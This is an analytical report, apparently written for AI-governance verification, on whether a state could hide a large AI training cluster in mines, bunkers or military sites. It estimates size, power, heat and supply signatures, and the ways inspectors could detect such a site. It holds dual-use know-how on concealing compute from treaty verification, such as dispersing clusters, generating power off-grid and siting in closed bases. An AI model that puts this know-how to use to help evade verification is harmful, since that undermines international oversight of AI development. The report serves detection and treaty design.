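# Underground, hardened and military-site data centers as hiding places for AI computing

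## What has to be hidden, and the example used throughout

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit how powerful those systems may become, and most of the proposals depend on knowing where the computers are. A state that wanted to cheat would need to put its computers somewhere that other states did not know about or could not enter. Armed forces have long kept command posts, weapons and laboratories in tunnels, bunkers and fenced-off bases, so these are natural places to look. It is much less clear that such places would work for AI, because a large data center draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes and turns practically all of it into heat. Specialists disagree about how well a state could hide that.

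### What an AI cluster is

The basic unit is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. Training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators working on one calculation for months, so operators mount them in servers, stack the servers in racks and wire the racks together into a cluster.

Wiring a large cluster is complex. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes a reference design for 8,192 accelerators in which 256 network switches connect to 36 more in racks of their own. The optical cables that link racks to the nearest switches reach only about 50 metres, so the layout has to be dense. Clusters also break down often. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions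 rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 70,000 would have one roughly every 45 minutes. Many of the common repairs have to be done by hand, such as unplugging an optical transceiver, cleaning it and plugging it back in.

A state can't completely seal off a cluster inside a mountain, because electricity must flow in and heat must flow out continuously, and technicians and spare parts need to come and go. Each of these leaves a signature, meaning any trace of a facility that an outsider could observe.

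### Why agreements rely on declarations

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue for controlling the hardware because it is physical, so inspectors can count and watch it. They also point out that national technical means (a state's own satellites and other sensors) can show the broad shape of another state's investment in computing or power, but not what the chips are calculating.

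For that reason the proposals would require each state to submit a declaration, a formal report of the sites and equipment that the agreement covers, and verifiers would then check the declared sites closely. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm that declared computing follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared computing, and that nobody owns a large cluster missing from the declarations. A rational cheat would target the weakest of these checks, so the regime is about as strong as that check.

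An undeclared site is a data center that a state must report under the agreement but has not. Equipment installed at declared sites, such as cameras and power meters, cannot detect a forbidden training run at an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

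### Three kinds of site

An unknown underground data center is one whose existence the state conceals, so other parties have no location to ask about. To find it, they would have to notice the digging, the electricity supply or the heat, and then work out that these belong to a data center rather than a mine or a metro line.

A hardened site is a facility built to survive attack, by burial or by reinforced construction. Many are already publicly known. Everyone may know that a command bunker exists and roughly how big it is, while the state conceals that some of its halls now hold accelerators.

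A closed site is a military, weapons or intelligence installation whose location may be public but whose interior outsiders may not see. It need not be underground or reinforced, because guards and secrecy law conceal the interior, as rock does at underground sites. Here too, the state hides what the site is used for. A weapons laboratory has other reasons to have supercomputers and a high-capacity power line, so a large electricity supply is much weaker evidence of hidden AI computing there than it would be in an empty valley. The agreement may also keep inspectors out by exempting military or intelligence activities from declaration or inspection on national-security grounds.

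The two forms of concealment call for different evidence. Finding a hidden location means searching a whole country, while the difficulty with a known bunker or base is establishing what goes on inside. An early treatment, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), covers a milder version of the second problem, in which chips are kept in secret rooms at declared data centers or in areas reported to contain none. It proposes checking the building against its design documents and inspecting for undeclared items. Both require going inside, which closed sites are meant to prevent.

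### The 100 MW example

Whether these hiding places work depends heavily on the size of the data center, so this report uses one example throughout. The 100 MW example is an imagined undeclared site that draws 100 megawatts continuously. That is about as much electricity as 90,000 American homes use, based on a comparison that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes for a smaller cluster.

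The 100 MW example holds about 67,000 to 77,000 H100s, and 70,000 is a good enough working figure for most purposes. An H100 draws about 0.7 kW, so 100,000 of them need 70 MW for the chips alone. Teague and colleagues estimate that processors, network cards, power supplies and switches raise the total to about 150 MW. Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kW, or about 130 MW for 100,000 chips. These two totals give the range used here, 1.3 to 1.5 kW per installed H100. Some estimates include less overhead. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kW per H100, so their "10,000 H100" site is a 10 MW site, which would hold around 7,000 H100s under the range used here.

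The chips would cost about $2.1 billion at $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a commercial American data center of this size loses more than $500 million over its life if it opens a year late, but a government intent on evasion would accept losses that no company would.

An evader would prefer newer chips. The standard unit for comparing chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak performance of one H100. Nvidia's newer B200 performs a little over twice as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. Teague and colleagues suggest 200 MW as a high-end figure for a cluster of H200s or B200s. That is 2 kW per chip if the cluster still has 100,000 chips. At that power per chip, the 100 MW example holds 50,000 B200s, or roughly 110,000 H100e.

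For comparison, a 10 MW site is small enough to pass for many other things, and about 700 MW is the scale of the giant campuses that AI companies build in the open. The table also gives the time each site would need for a training run of $10^{25}$ or $10^{27}$ operations, assuming 700 H100s per megawatt, each sustaining 40% of its peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| Site | H100s | H100e if filled with B200s | Time for $10^{25}$ operations on H100s | Time for $10^{27}$ operations on H100s |
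|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 6,700–7,700 | about 11,000 | 6 weeks | 11 years |
| 100 MW | 67,000–77,000 | about 110,000 | 4 days | 14 months |
| 700 MW | 470,000–540,000 | about 790,000 | 14 hours | 2 months |

Those two totals are limits that people have proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap the computing used in one training run. One cap is $10^{24}$ operations, one is $10^{25}$ and two are $10^{27}$. The 100 MW example would exceed the lowest cap in about ten hours, but would need more than a year to exceed the highest, or eight to nine months with B200s. So even the 10 MW site would be a serious violation of a strict agreement, while the 100 MW example would be only just big enough to be worth building under a loose one.

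These relations change over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chips' performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If both rates hold, a 10 MW site will be able to do in about eighteen months what a 100 MW site can do today. If the agreement keeps new chips from reaching the hidden site, only the algorithms improve, and catching up takes about two years.

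### What the verification literature expects

Baker and colleagues expect little from searching for buildings. They propose six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Equipment installed in declared data centers doesn't help against an undeclared cluster, so the layers must instead rely on chips or servers that block unapproved work, on tracing each chip from the factory to its destruction, and on people who disclose what they know. Satellite images and inspections of suspect sites appear only in a list of fifteen supplements, because such methods "would struggle" to find a hidden data center with strong operational security.

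According to the same paper, though, building underground, or inside something that looks like another kind of facility, would cost more and need more accomplices, any of whom could become an informant. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff or the people who built the data center. Still, a state can vet and watch a small team, and AI itself may reduce the number of engineers needed.

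Scher and Thiergart would also rather track chips than search for data centers, partly because fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips. Most data centers also have nothing to do with AI, and some run a government's classified networks, so inspecting them all would be laborious and politically difficult. But their main argument is that small covert sites may escape detection. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several distant clusters. A state could replace a single site of 100,000 H100s with twenty sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW, and a government could afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. They call the single large site "likely detectable" but think a state could probably hide each of the twenty smaller ones.

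Tracing can't account for all the AI chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from data compiled by the research group Epoch AI, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a traceable owner. After allowing for further tracing, they leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. The 100 MW example needs about 7% of those. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers covers facilities with only 15% of the chips. Supply records alone therefore can't rule the example out, and somebody has to look for the site.

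Other work is more hopeful about imagery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the hardware gives off so much heat. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* showed that construction at two large sites, in Memphis and in the United Arab Emirates, did not match what the companies had announced.

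None of those owners was trying to hide a building. The encouraging results on detection come from large sites in plain view, and the strongest doubts concern clusters of a few megawatts scattered among thousands of ordinary buildings. There is little evidence about a single 100 MW site under rock, which fits neither case. Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to assessing one. They conclude that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e in a state that actively conceals its work. They add that the effect of concealment is poorly studied and that intelligence agencies may see more than the open literature suggests. Teague and colleagues, who examined the seabed as a hiding place, rate underground halls as more practical and disguised industrial buildings as easier still.

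That leaves two positions that can't both be right about the 100 MW example. One is that a site big enough to break a serious agreement needs so much power, gives off so much heat and displaces so much rock that a competent observer can hardly miss it. The other is that burial blocks the view from above that the successful detections relied on, and other states would learn of the site from a defector or by luck, if at all.

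## Estimating a site's size from underground data centers that exist

An analyst who suspects an underground data center often has only the site's outline, such as an old mine plan or the dimensions of a bunker. To judge whether 100 MW of accelerators would fit, the analyst has to convert the number of chips into racks, then floor area, then excavated volume. Commercial operators have run computers in mines and bunkers since at least 2008, and their figures show how reliable this conversion is.

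### From chips to cubic metres

The 100 MW example has about 70,000 H100s. A 100 kW rack holds about 70 of them, because nine eight-chip servers use up to 10.2 kW each and their share of the network equipment brings the total to about 100 kW. The site therefore needs about 1,000 racks. This is a slight overestimate, because pumps, fans and transformers use part of the supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. Lefdal Mine in Norway guarantees a PUE of 1.15, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a reprint of a feature from the trade magazine DCD. At that ratio, 87 MW would reach the racks, enough for 870 of them. A figure of 1,000 racks is still close enough for this estimate, because the other uncertainties are much larger.

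Racks this dense need liquid cooling. At Lefdal, air cooling handles up to 50 kW per rack, while the available liquid systems handle 300 kW.

A rack covers roughly 1 m², but the hall also needs space for aisles in front of and behind each rack, coolant pumps, network racks and moving equipment. At an assumed 8 m² of hall per rack, 1,000 racks need 8,000 m². Transformers, switchgear, batteries and heat exchangers need separate space, which depends on the site's power rather than the number of racks. At an assumed 120 m² per megawatt, 100 MW adds 12,000 m². The total is 20,000 m². With 8-metre ceilings, the volume is 160,000 m³, or about 64 Olympic swimming pools.

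In general, for a site of $P$ megawatts with racks of $d$ kilowatts, the floor area in square metres is

$$A = P\left(\frac{8000}{d} + 120\right)$$

One surface building supports the example's split between racks and plant, which gives racks 40% of the floor. Mission Critical's *Green Mountain completes expansion of data center in Oslo* describes a 13.5 MW building of 10,000 m² with three floors of 1,300 m² each for racks, or 39% of the total.

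| Power per rack | Racks | Hall area | Plant area | Total area | Volume at 8 m | Heat to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kW | 2,000 | 16,000 m² | 12,000 m² | 28,000 m² | 224,000 m³ | 100 MW |
| 100 kW | 1,000 | 8,000 m² | 12,000 m² | 20,000 m² | 160,000 m³ | 100 MW |
| 300 kW | 333 | 2,700 m² | 12,000 m² | 14,700 m² | 117,000 m³ | 100 MW |

For the same total power, increasing rack density from 50 kW to 300 kW cuts the number of racks by five-sixths but the volume by only about half, and the heat output stays the same. The reduction in volume may be even smaller because denser racks are also bigger. Mats Andersson, Lefdal's chief commercial officer, expects some equipment to arrive within three or four years as single units measuring 3 by 6 metres and weighing about 16 tonnes.

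### Checking the estimate

Most real facilities are roomier than this. The closest comparison is a Second World War air-raid shelter in Gothenburg, which the Swedish internet company Bahnhof is converting. Baxtel's directory entry *Bahnhof* gives its area, ceiling height and planned power. Cloudscene's *SVG-Rennesoy* gives the floor area of a former NATO ammunition store at Rennesøy in Norway, and the site's operator, Green Mountain, gives its maximum power. Figures for new AI buildings on the surface come from Polar, for its Drangedal campus, and from Green Mountain's *SVG-Undheim*.

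| Facility | Type | Computing power | Floor area | Area per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 MW example | Underground | 100 MW | 20,000 m² | 200 m² |
| Gothenburg (planned) | Underground | 20 MW | 6,000 m² | 300 m² |
| Drangedal (planned) | Surface | 40 MW | 21,300 m² | 530 m² |
| Oslo | Surface | 13.5 MW | 10,000 m² | 740 m² |
| Rennesøy (at maximum) | Underground | 25 MW | 22,600 m² | 900 m² |
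| Undheim (under construction) | Surface | 80 MW | 76,000 m² | 950 m² |

At these ratios, 100 MW would need 30,000 to 95,000 m², so a 20,000 m² site would be compact. Part of the gap is probably because some owners count offices and corridors while others count only technical space. Older commercial halls also serve customers whose racks draw far less than 100 kW.

Floor area also counts every storey, but the relevant measure underground is volume. Rennesøy has two-storey buildings inside its mountain halls. Two storeys in an 8-metre cavern would give the example 40,000 m² of floor in the same 160,000 m³.

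Estimates by volume agree more closely. The Gothenburg shelter has 9-metre ceilings, which gives about 54,000 m³ for 20 MW, or 270,000 m³ when scaled to 100 MW. Lefdal's standard halls are 12 metres high, have up to 800 m² per floor and supply 10 to 15 MW each. A 100 MW site would need seven to ten of these halls, which would occupy at most 67,000 to 96,000 m³, not counting shared plant. An analyst could reasonably assume 120,000 to 270,000 m³ for the rooms of a 100 MW site.

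Tunnels add to the excavation. The spiral road into Lefdal is 1,300 metres long, 14 metres wide and 8.5 metres high, according to Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine*. That is about 155,000 m³, nearly as much as all the rooms in the example. Miners cut the road to bring out ore, and a purpose-built site could need less tunnel space, but an estimate based only on the halls may leave out a large part of the digging.

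The conversion is much less useful in reverse, for estimating computing capacity from floor area. A bunker with 5,000 m² of floor could hold 5 or 6 MW of computers at Rennesøy's ratio, or about 34 MW with 300 kW racks. The choice of chip matters nearly as much as the density of the racks, because the number of H100e per megawatt can differ fivefold. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects 265,000 H100e on 92 MW of computing power at a Norwegian surface campus by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100e on 221 MW at a campus in Inner Mongolia, where Epoch believes the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. The same bunker could therefore hold anything from 3,000 to nearly 100,000 H100e. Its size rules out some very large clusters but is little evidence of whether it contains a cluster at all.

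At the chip efficiency in the Narvik figure, the 100 MW in the example would support well over 200,000 H100e, about twice the number given earlier for B200s. With the Huawei chips, it would support about 56,000.

### What operators have built underground

Lefdal is the largest and best documented of the open sites. It is a former olivine mine with about 120,000 m² of usable floor in 75 chambers. Its owners have long advertised 200 MW, and they now hope to add another 200 MW on a lower level. ABB, which supplied the electrical system, once described growth from 10 MW to 200 MW over three years. The built capacity is far smaller. 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that agreed in 2026 to buy a majority stake, reports 37 MW in operation and 43 MW under construction. The DCD feature reports 80 MW in use, which apparently includes the capacity still under construction.

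Nine years after opening, the mine has unused space but runs at a little over a third of the example's power. Andersson told Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* that power supply limits the site more than space does. BeBeez reports that the site could draw only 20 MW until April 2023, when a new connection to the regional 132 kV network raised the limit to 80 MW.

Construction inside the mine is quick by comparison. A customer typically waits about 12 months from contract to deployment, and Lefdal builds three halls at a time. If each hall took a year and supplied 10 to 15 MW, building 100 MW would take two to three years, without any digging. Cold water from the fjord cools the halls through heat exchangers. Twelve of these, at 7.5 MW each, serve the main level. The mine has one entrance, and little else is visible on the rock face. Andersson says no local resident has ever complained.

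Rennesøy also uses fjord water, and has three separate grid supplies and standby generators. Its operator gives a maximum of 25 MW of computing, while Cloudscene's entry advertises room for two blocks of 26 MW. Neither figure is its current load. Digitalisation World's *Green Mountain continues to expand its Norwegian data centre capacity* mentions one completed expansion that added 3.5 MW. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), NATO left in 1997, and the municipality failed to attract a research institute before it leased the halls to Green Mountain. The cavern was therefore decades old before it held any servers, and its conversion time doesn't show how long such a place takes to dig.

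The Chinese internet company Tencent has a data center at Gui'an, in Guizhou province, with more than 30,000 m² of tunnels inside a hill about 100 metres high. DCD's *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* reports that the tunnels combine new excavation with natural caves. They have 50% more floor area than the example needs, but China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that only one-sixth of the site's planned 300,000 servers would be underground. If an ordinary server draws 300 to 500 watts, the underground servers would draw about 15 to 25 MW. Vertiv's *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*, a supplier's case study, describes factory-built modules that shortened installation and a cooling system that uses outside air and evaporating water.

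Tencent's tunnels at Gui'an, in Guizhou, are hard to miss. Deng's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* reports that they have five entrances, each about 15 metres high, on a 51-hectare site, and that state television broadcast footage of the construction. From a distance, the hill now looks green again. The number of entrances is a poor guide to a site's power, since Lefdal has only one and probably runs on more power than the Guizhou tunnels.

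Bahnhof's Pionen data center, 30 metres under Stockholm, is the least relevant of these sites to AI. With about 0.8 MW available, it could run fewer than 600 H100s. *The Art of the Data Center* (Alger, 2012) describes a former nuclear bunker of 1,000 m² that went online in September 2008, with a visible street entrance and two submarine diesel engines for standby power. Bahnhof's Gothenburg project is a better guide to timing. The company began the renovation in September 2025 and expects first operation at the end of 2027, more than two years later, even though the cavern already existed.

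In the United States, old limestone mines serve the same purpose. Miners leave pillars of rock to hold up the roof, so a worked-out mine has wide, level rooms that trucks can often enter. Iron Mountain, a records-storage company, runs a data center in one of these mines in western Pennsylvania. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* lists it among underground sites that appeal to customers for their security and steady temperature, but doesn't give the power or area needed to test the estimate.

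None of these operators has publicly reported an AI cluster close to the size of the example. The best-documented AI machine underground is Olivia, a research computer at Lefdal that its maker, HPE (2025), calls Norway's most powerful supercomputer. It has 304 Nvidia GH200s, each with one accelerator of the H100's generation, which makes it less than half a percent of the example's size. Taiga Cloud, a company that rents out AI chips, has also used the mine. DCD's *An AI cloud for Europe* reports that Taiga had thousands of older Nvidia chips across Lefdal and a Swedish site, and that the more than 20,000 H100s it promised were for Europe as a whole. Lefdal's current operating capacity could power about 26,000 H100s if it were used for nothing else, but the mine's tenants also include a carmaker and the Norwegian government.

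The engineering for a large underground cluster therefore exists, but at separate sites. Lefdal has dense enough racks and Gui'an has a big enough cavern, but the power at both is well below 100 MW. That low power is only weak evidence that such a cluster would be impractical, because commercial operators build only as fast as customers sign contracts. A government with its own chips would not need to wait for customers.

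### Hardening in 2026

Operators already had ordinary reasons to build underground before strikes on facilities in the Gulf in 2026 added a military one. Andersson says that using a former mine cuts Lefdal's building costs to 40 or 50% of those of a surface data center. The site is also close to cold water, and the rock keeps out intruders. In April 2026, Microsoft hinted that it might build protected data centers in response to events in the Middle East, according to ServerNews' Russian-language report *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Hardened compute*, sees fortified sites as an addition to ordinary campuses, used for the most valuable work.

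The same ServerNews report describes the most specific plan so far. Traysar, which develops underground construction technology for the American military, has a truck-based drilling platform called Terminus. In October, Traysar announced a partnership with Armada, a maker of modular data centers whose equipment the US Navy has used in exercises. The two companies want to put AI computing underground at many separate sites and link them into a network, so that no critical task depends on a single site. Each site could also run without a connection to outside networks.

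So far the companies only plan to study the idea and have not announced a finished site. Armada's two largest modules draw 1.77 MW and 10 MW, so matching the example would take 57 of the smaller or ten of the larger. w.media's *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut* (2026) reports that Armada designed the 10 MW model to fit inside existing structures. A lawful network of this kind would look much like the scattered clusters of about 6 MW that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably hide.

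As lawful underground data centers become more common, finding another underground one becomes less suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the large data centers an analyst examines are undeclared AI sites, and that half of those are underground. If one lawful data center in 500 is underground, a newly found underground one has about a 72% chance of being an undeclared AI site. If one in 20 is underground, the chance drops to about 9%.

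A legitimate reason to build a data center underground doesn't justify leaving it off a declaration. Lefdal is nearly invisible from the road, yet its investors publish its capacity, its tenants announce their computers and journalists get tours. An underground data center with no known customers, owner or grid contract would still stand out among commercial sites. Military sites are harder to judge, because an army that hardens its computers against attack also has a legitimate reason to keep them secret. A military site's rock cover and secrecy would therefore be weak evidence of hidden AI computing, and an analyst would need evidence that the site draws more power than its stated purpose requires.

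## Tracing a site's electricity supply

An analyst who suspects that a bunker or base uses more power than its stated purpose requires can start with the equipment that delivers the power. The 100 MW example needs a high-voltage connection, because at low voltage the current would be too large. For a three-phase line,

$$P = \sqrt{3}\,V I$$

where $P$ is the power, $V$ the voltage between conductors and $I$ the current in each one. At 132 kV, the voltage of Lefdal's connection, 100 MW needs about 440 amperes. At 11 kV, a common voltage for local distribution, it needs about 5,250. Losses rise with the square of the current, so the same conductor would waste 144 times as much power.

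### What has to reach the site

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes the path of power from the grid to the servers. A high-voltage line feeds one or more main transformers, which lower the voltage. Cables then carry the power to smaller substations around the site. From there it passes through uninterruptible power supplies, battery-backed units that keep the servers running during short faults. Switchgear (circuit breakers and isolating switches) protects each stage, and backup generators take over in a long outage.

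Nearly all of the supply equipment can go underground. Some hydropower stations inside mountains already have their transformers in caverns, and a buried cable can replace the last few kilometres of overhead line. But the overhead line usually connects to the cable at a fenced compound on the surface, and the cable trench is easy to see while it is open. The grid substation that feeds the site also needs extra switchgear to serve an unidentified customer. The main transformers can weigh 100 tonnes or more each, so they travel on special road or rail vehicles. Baker and colleagues suggest that documents from data center suppliers could help reveal hidden sites. Records of these large transformers are good candidates because factories build them to order.

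Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes AI data centers at surface sites from warehouses by their substations, rows of diesel backup generators and cooling equipment. Most American substations are in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a rectangular building with cables coming out of it. Air-quality permits can also give the number and size of the generators. Epoch AI had six sources on power for the campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, which put each building at between 139 and 190 MW. An analyst might have only one or two sources for an underground site in a secretive state.

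A site without backup generators could still house an AI data center. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes far below a data center's peak demand, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so a government could accept the interruptions.

A substation's heat can also show whether the site is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that substations, chillers and cooling plant are visible in the company's thermal satellite images. This is a vendor's claim, and if the transformers lose 0.5% of the power passing through them, 100 MW produces only about 0.5 MW of heat at the substation. Still, a warm substation beside a supposedly closed mine would justify a closer look.

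### Secret plants in the Urals

In the 1950s, American intelligence analysts traced closed sites by their power supply, and later photographs let them check their results. Lowenhaupt, who worked in the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division, describes the work in *The Decryption of a Picture*. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled power flows around Boston, found a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals power network. A board on the wall showed power stations, lines and substations, but censors had taped over the names.

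Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station from the way its lines joined, because a Soviet trade journal had printed the same diagram. He identified others by comparing the number of generator symbols with what a British delegation had seen. To place the lines on a map, he used published line lengths, reports from returned prisoners of war and balloon photographs. In one photograph, the width of a cut through the forest suggested two 110 kV lines. Another showed that a 220 kV line bypassed the city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the power station at the line's northern end served only to supply two secret sites.

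By April 1959 Reeves had estimates for three sites:

- 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, for the uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk
- 150 MW, give or take 30%, for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym
- up to 100 MW for an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura

A U-2 spy plane photographed the first and third of these in July. The estimate for the enrichment plant was only about 10% too high. The photographs showed that Reeves had been right to work from lines and generating stations rather than from the substation symbols.

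The third site, Nizhnyaya Tura, is closest in size to the 100 MW example. He had only an upper limit on its power and did not know what the site was for. It turned out to be a factory and store for nuclear weapons, which nobody could have worked out from the megawatts. The method was also slow, drawing on 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals.

Satellites have since made the mapping easier. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* used early satellite photographs to add power lines and stations that aircraft had not covered. Interpreting a plant is harder than finding its power line. According to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, analysts expected good photographs of a secret plant to show how much power and cooling water it used. Interpreting them took months because Soviet engineers had designed their plants differently from American ones. Analysts looking for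 a large AI cluster under rock would have the same difficulty, with no known example for comparison.

### Generating power on site

A site with its own power plant may have no outside power line to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that off-grid generation makes it relatively easy to evade power monitoring at any scale. It does keep the site's consumption out of a utility's billing records, but a 100 MW plant is large and would itself have to be hidden.

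Most power plants turn more of their fuel into heat than into electricity. If a plant of efficiency $\eta$ delivers $P$ megawatts to computers on the same site, the total heat is

$$Q = \frac{P}{\eta}$$

because the electricity also ends up as heat. At one-third efficiency, typical of a reactor driving steam turbines, the plant rejects 2 MW for each megawatt it delivers. The 100 MW example would then have to get rid of 300 MW. A gas or diesel plant at 40% brings the total to 250 MW.

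| Supply | Heat at the site | What must arrive | What an analyst could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 100 MW | High-voltage line or cable | Line end, transformers, new switchgear at the grid substation |
| Nearby dam | 100 MW | Short line or cable | Turbines with no matching customers |
| Nearby fuel-burning power station | 100 MW, plus 150–200 MW at the station | Short line or cable | A station larger than its known customers need |
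| Gas turbines on site | 250 MW | About 600,000 m³ of gas a day | Pipeline, air intakes, hot exhaust |
| Diesel engines on site | 250 MW | About 600 m³ of fuel a day | Tankers, storage tanks, dozens of exhausts |
| Reactor on site | 300 MW | Nuclear fuel, at long intervals | Cooling water, nuclear staff and security |

Diesel is the least plausible source for continuous running. It holds about 36 megajoules per litre, so the example site would burn about 7 litres a second. A 30 m³ road tanker would have to arrive every 72 minutes, day and night. The site would also need 33 to 50 engines of 2 to 3 MW each running at once.

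Running on gas avoids the need for tankers but requires a pipeline. Turbines of this total size also take in about 200 to 300 kilograms of air a second, so an underground turbine hall needs large openings for intake and exhaust.

A dam is harder to judge because it gives off almost no heat and has an obvious reason to exist. With a 100-metre drop and 90% efficiency, it would need about 113 m³ of water a second to supply the example. An analyst might estimate the flow from the river and the reservoir, but can't measure the current in the outgoing lines from a photograph. The remaining option is Reeves's approach of listing the customers those lines could serve and checking whether there are enough of them to use the dam's output.

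### What naval reactors prove

Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for AI training, partly because American naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity each and at least 100 exist. A reactor from the upper end of that range could run the 100 MW example without a power line, a gas pipe or tanker deliveries. Some submarine cores last for decades without refuelling.

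The existing reactors are in ships and submarines, so a hidden site would need a new one or one taken from a vessel, and only a handful of states build them. In most nuclear-powered ships, much of the steam drives the propellers, so a land site would need extra generators to turn the full output into electricity. The example cluster would need four units if each then gave 30 MW, but only one if it gave 150 MW. With a single reactor, the whole cluster would stop whenever the reactor did.

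Heat is a bigger problem. A ship can release its heat into the surrounding sea, but a land site must release 300 MW into a river, a lake, coastal water or the air. A reactor therefore removes the signatures that are easiest to follow on the ground but triples the heat the site must release.

Each of the scattered 6 MW sites that worry Scher and Thiergart could use an ordinary local supply, and a naval reactor would be far too big for it. A reactor is more relevant to a single large site, which a state with a naval nuclear programme could power. Whether it could do so covertly depends on whether it could hide the heat.

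### Telling a data center from a smelter, a mine or a base

A 100 MW supply could belong to many kinds of lawful user. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, and cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The mines average 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW.

Industrial explanations for a site's electricity use are fairly easy to test, because factories and mines move material. Smelting aluminium takes roughly 14 MWh per tonne, so a smelter drawing 100 MW all year should produce about 63,000 tonnes of metal and bring in nearly twice that weight of alumina. A mine that uses 25 kWh to process each tonne of ore would handle about 96,000 tonnes a day at 100 MW, and would need somewhere to put the waste. If a site has far too little train and truck traffic and waste for its power supply, something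 else is using the electricity.

A site's daily load profile can also help show what its electricity is used for. Offices and housing use less power at night, while a training cluster runs around the clock. Training looks like a steady industrial load at hourly resolution, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026). A flat profile is therefore evidence against barracks or workshops, but the load could still come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

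Measurements every second or faster can separate some of these. Accelerators in one training run compute together, then pause together to exchange results. The same review reports that a facility's power can fall towards an idle level of 20 to 25% within seconds and recover as quickly. In the 100 MW example, that would be a 75 to 80 MW swing. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with smelters and chip factories, whose demand changes slowly, and *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026) contrasts it with ordinary data centers, whose demand is fairly constant. Steel mills are a closer match. *From Barrier to Bridge* quotes a Texas grid official who compared the mills' fast, large ramps to those of AI data centers.

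Engineers at Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, noticed power swings from a data center's substation after a nearby line failed. Vanfretti (2026) reports that the swings first looked like a problem with the grid's stability, but longer records showed that the load itself was cycling. Cheerla gives the frequency as about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives typical ranges for these oscillations of 0.1 to 1 Hz and 5 to 59 Hz. Standard grid sensors report 30 or 60 times a second, too slowly to capture the top of the higher range.

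The rhythm of power demand might also link scattered sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) argues that when one training job runs across several campuses, the same cycle should appear at each campus's substation, in telemetry that utilities already collect. This would help detect a run divided among twenty small clusters. However, newer training methods let distant clusters exchange results less often, which would probably weaken the match.

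It is too early to rely heavily on these patterns. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) models three typical load shapes, from brief dips to a square wave, but Cheerla finds that almost all such simulations use load profiles that are synthetic or derived from computer workloads. Lawful operators also have reasons to smooth their demand. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a facility's oscillations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW, so the demand of a compliant 100 MW data center might show little rhythm.

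A foreign analyst usually cannot get a site's electricity meter readings, because the meters belong to the host country's utility or to the site itself. Power profiles will mostly be useful once the host has agreed to share records or let inspectors install a meter.

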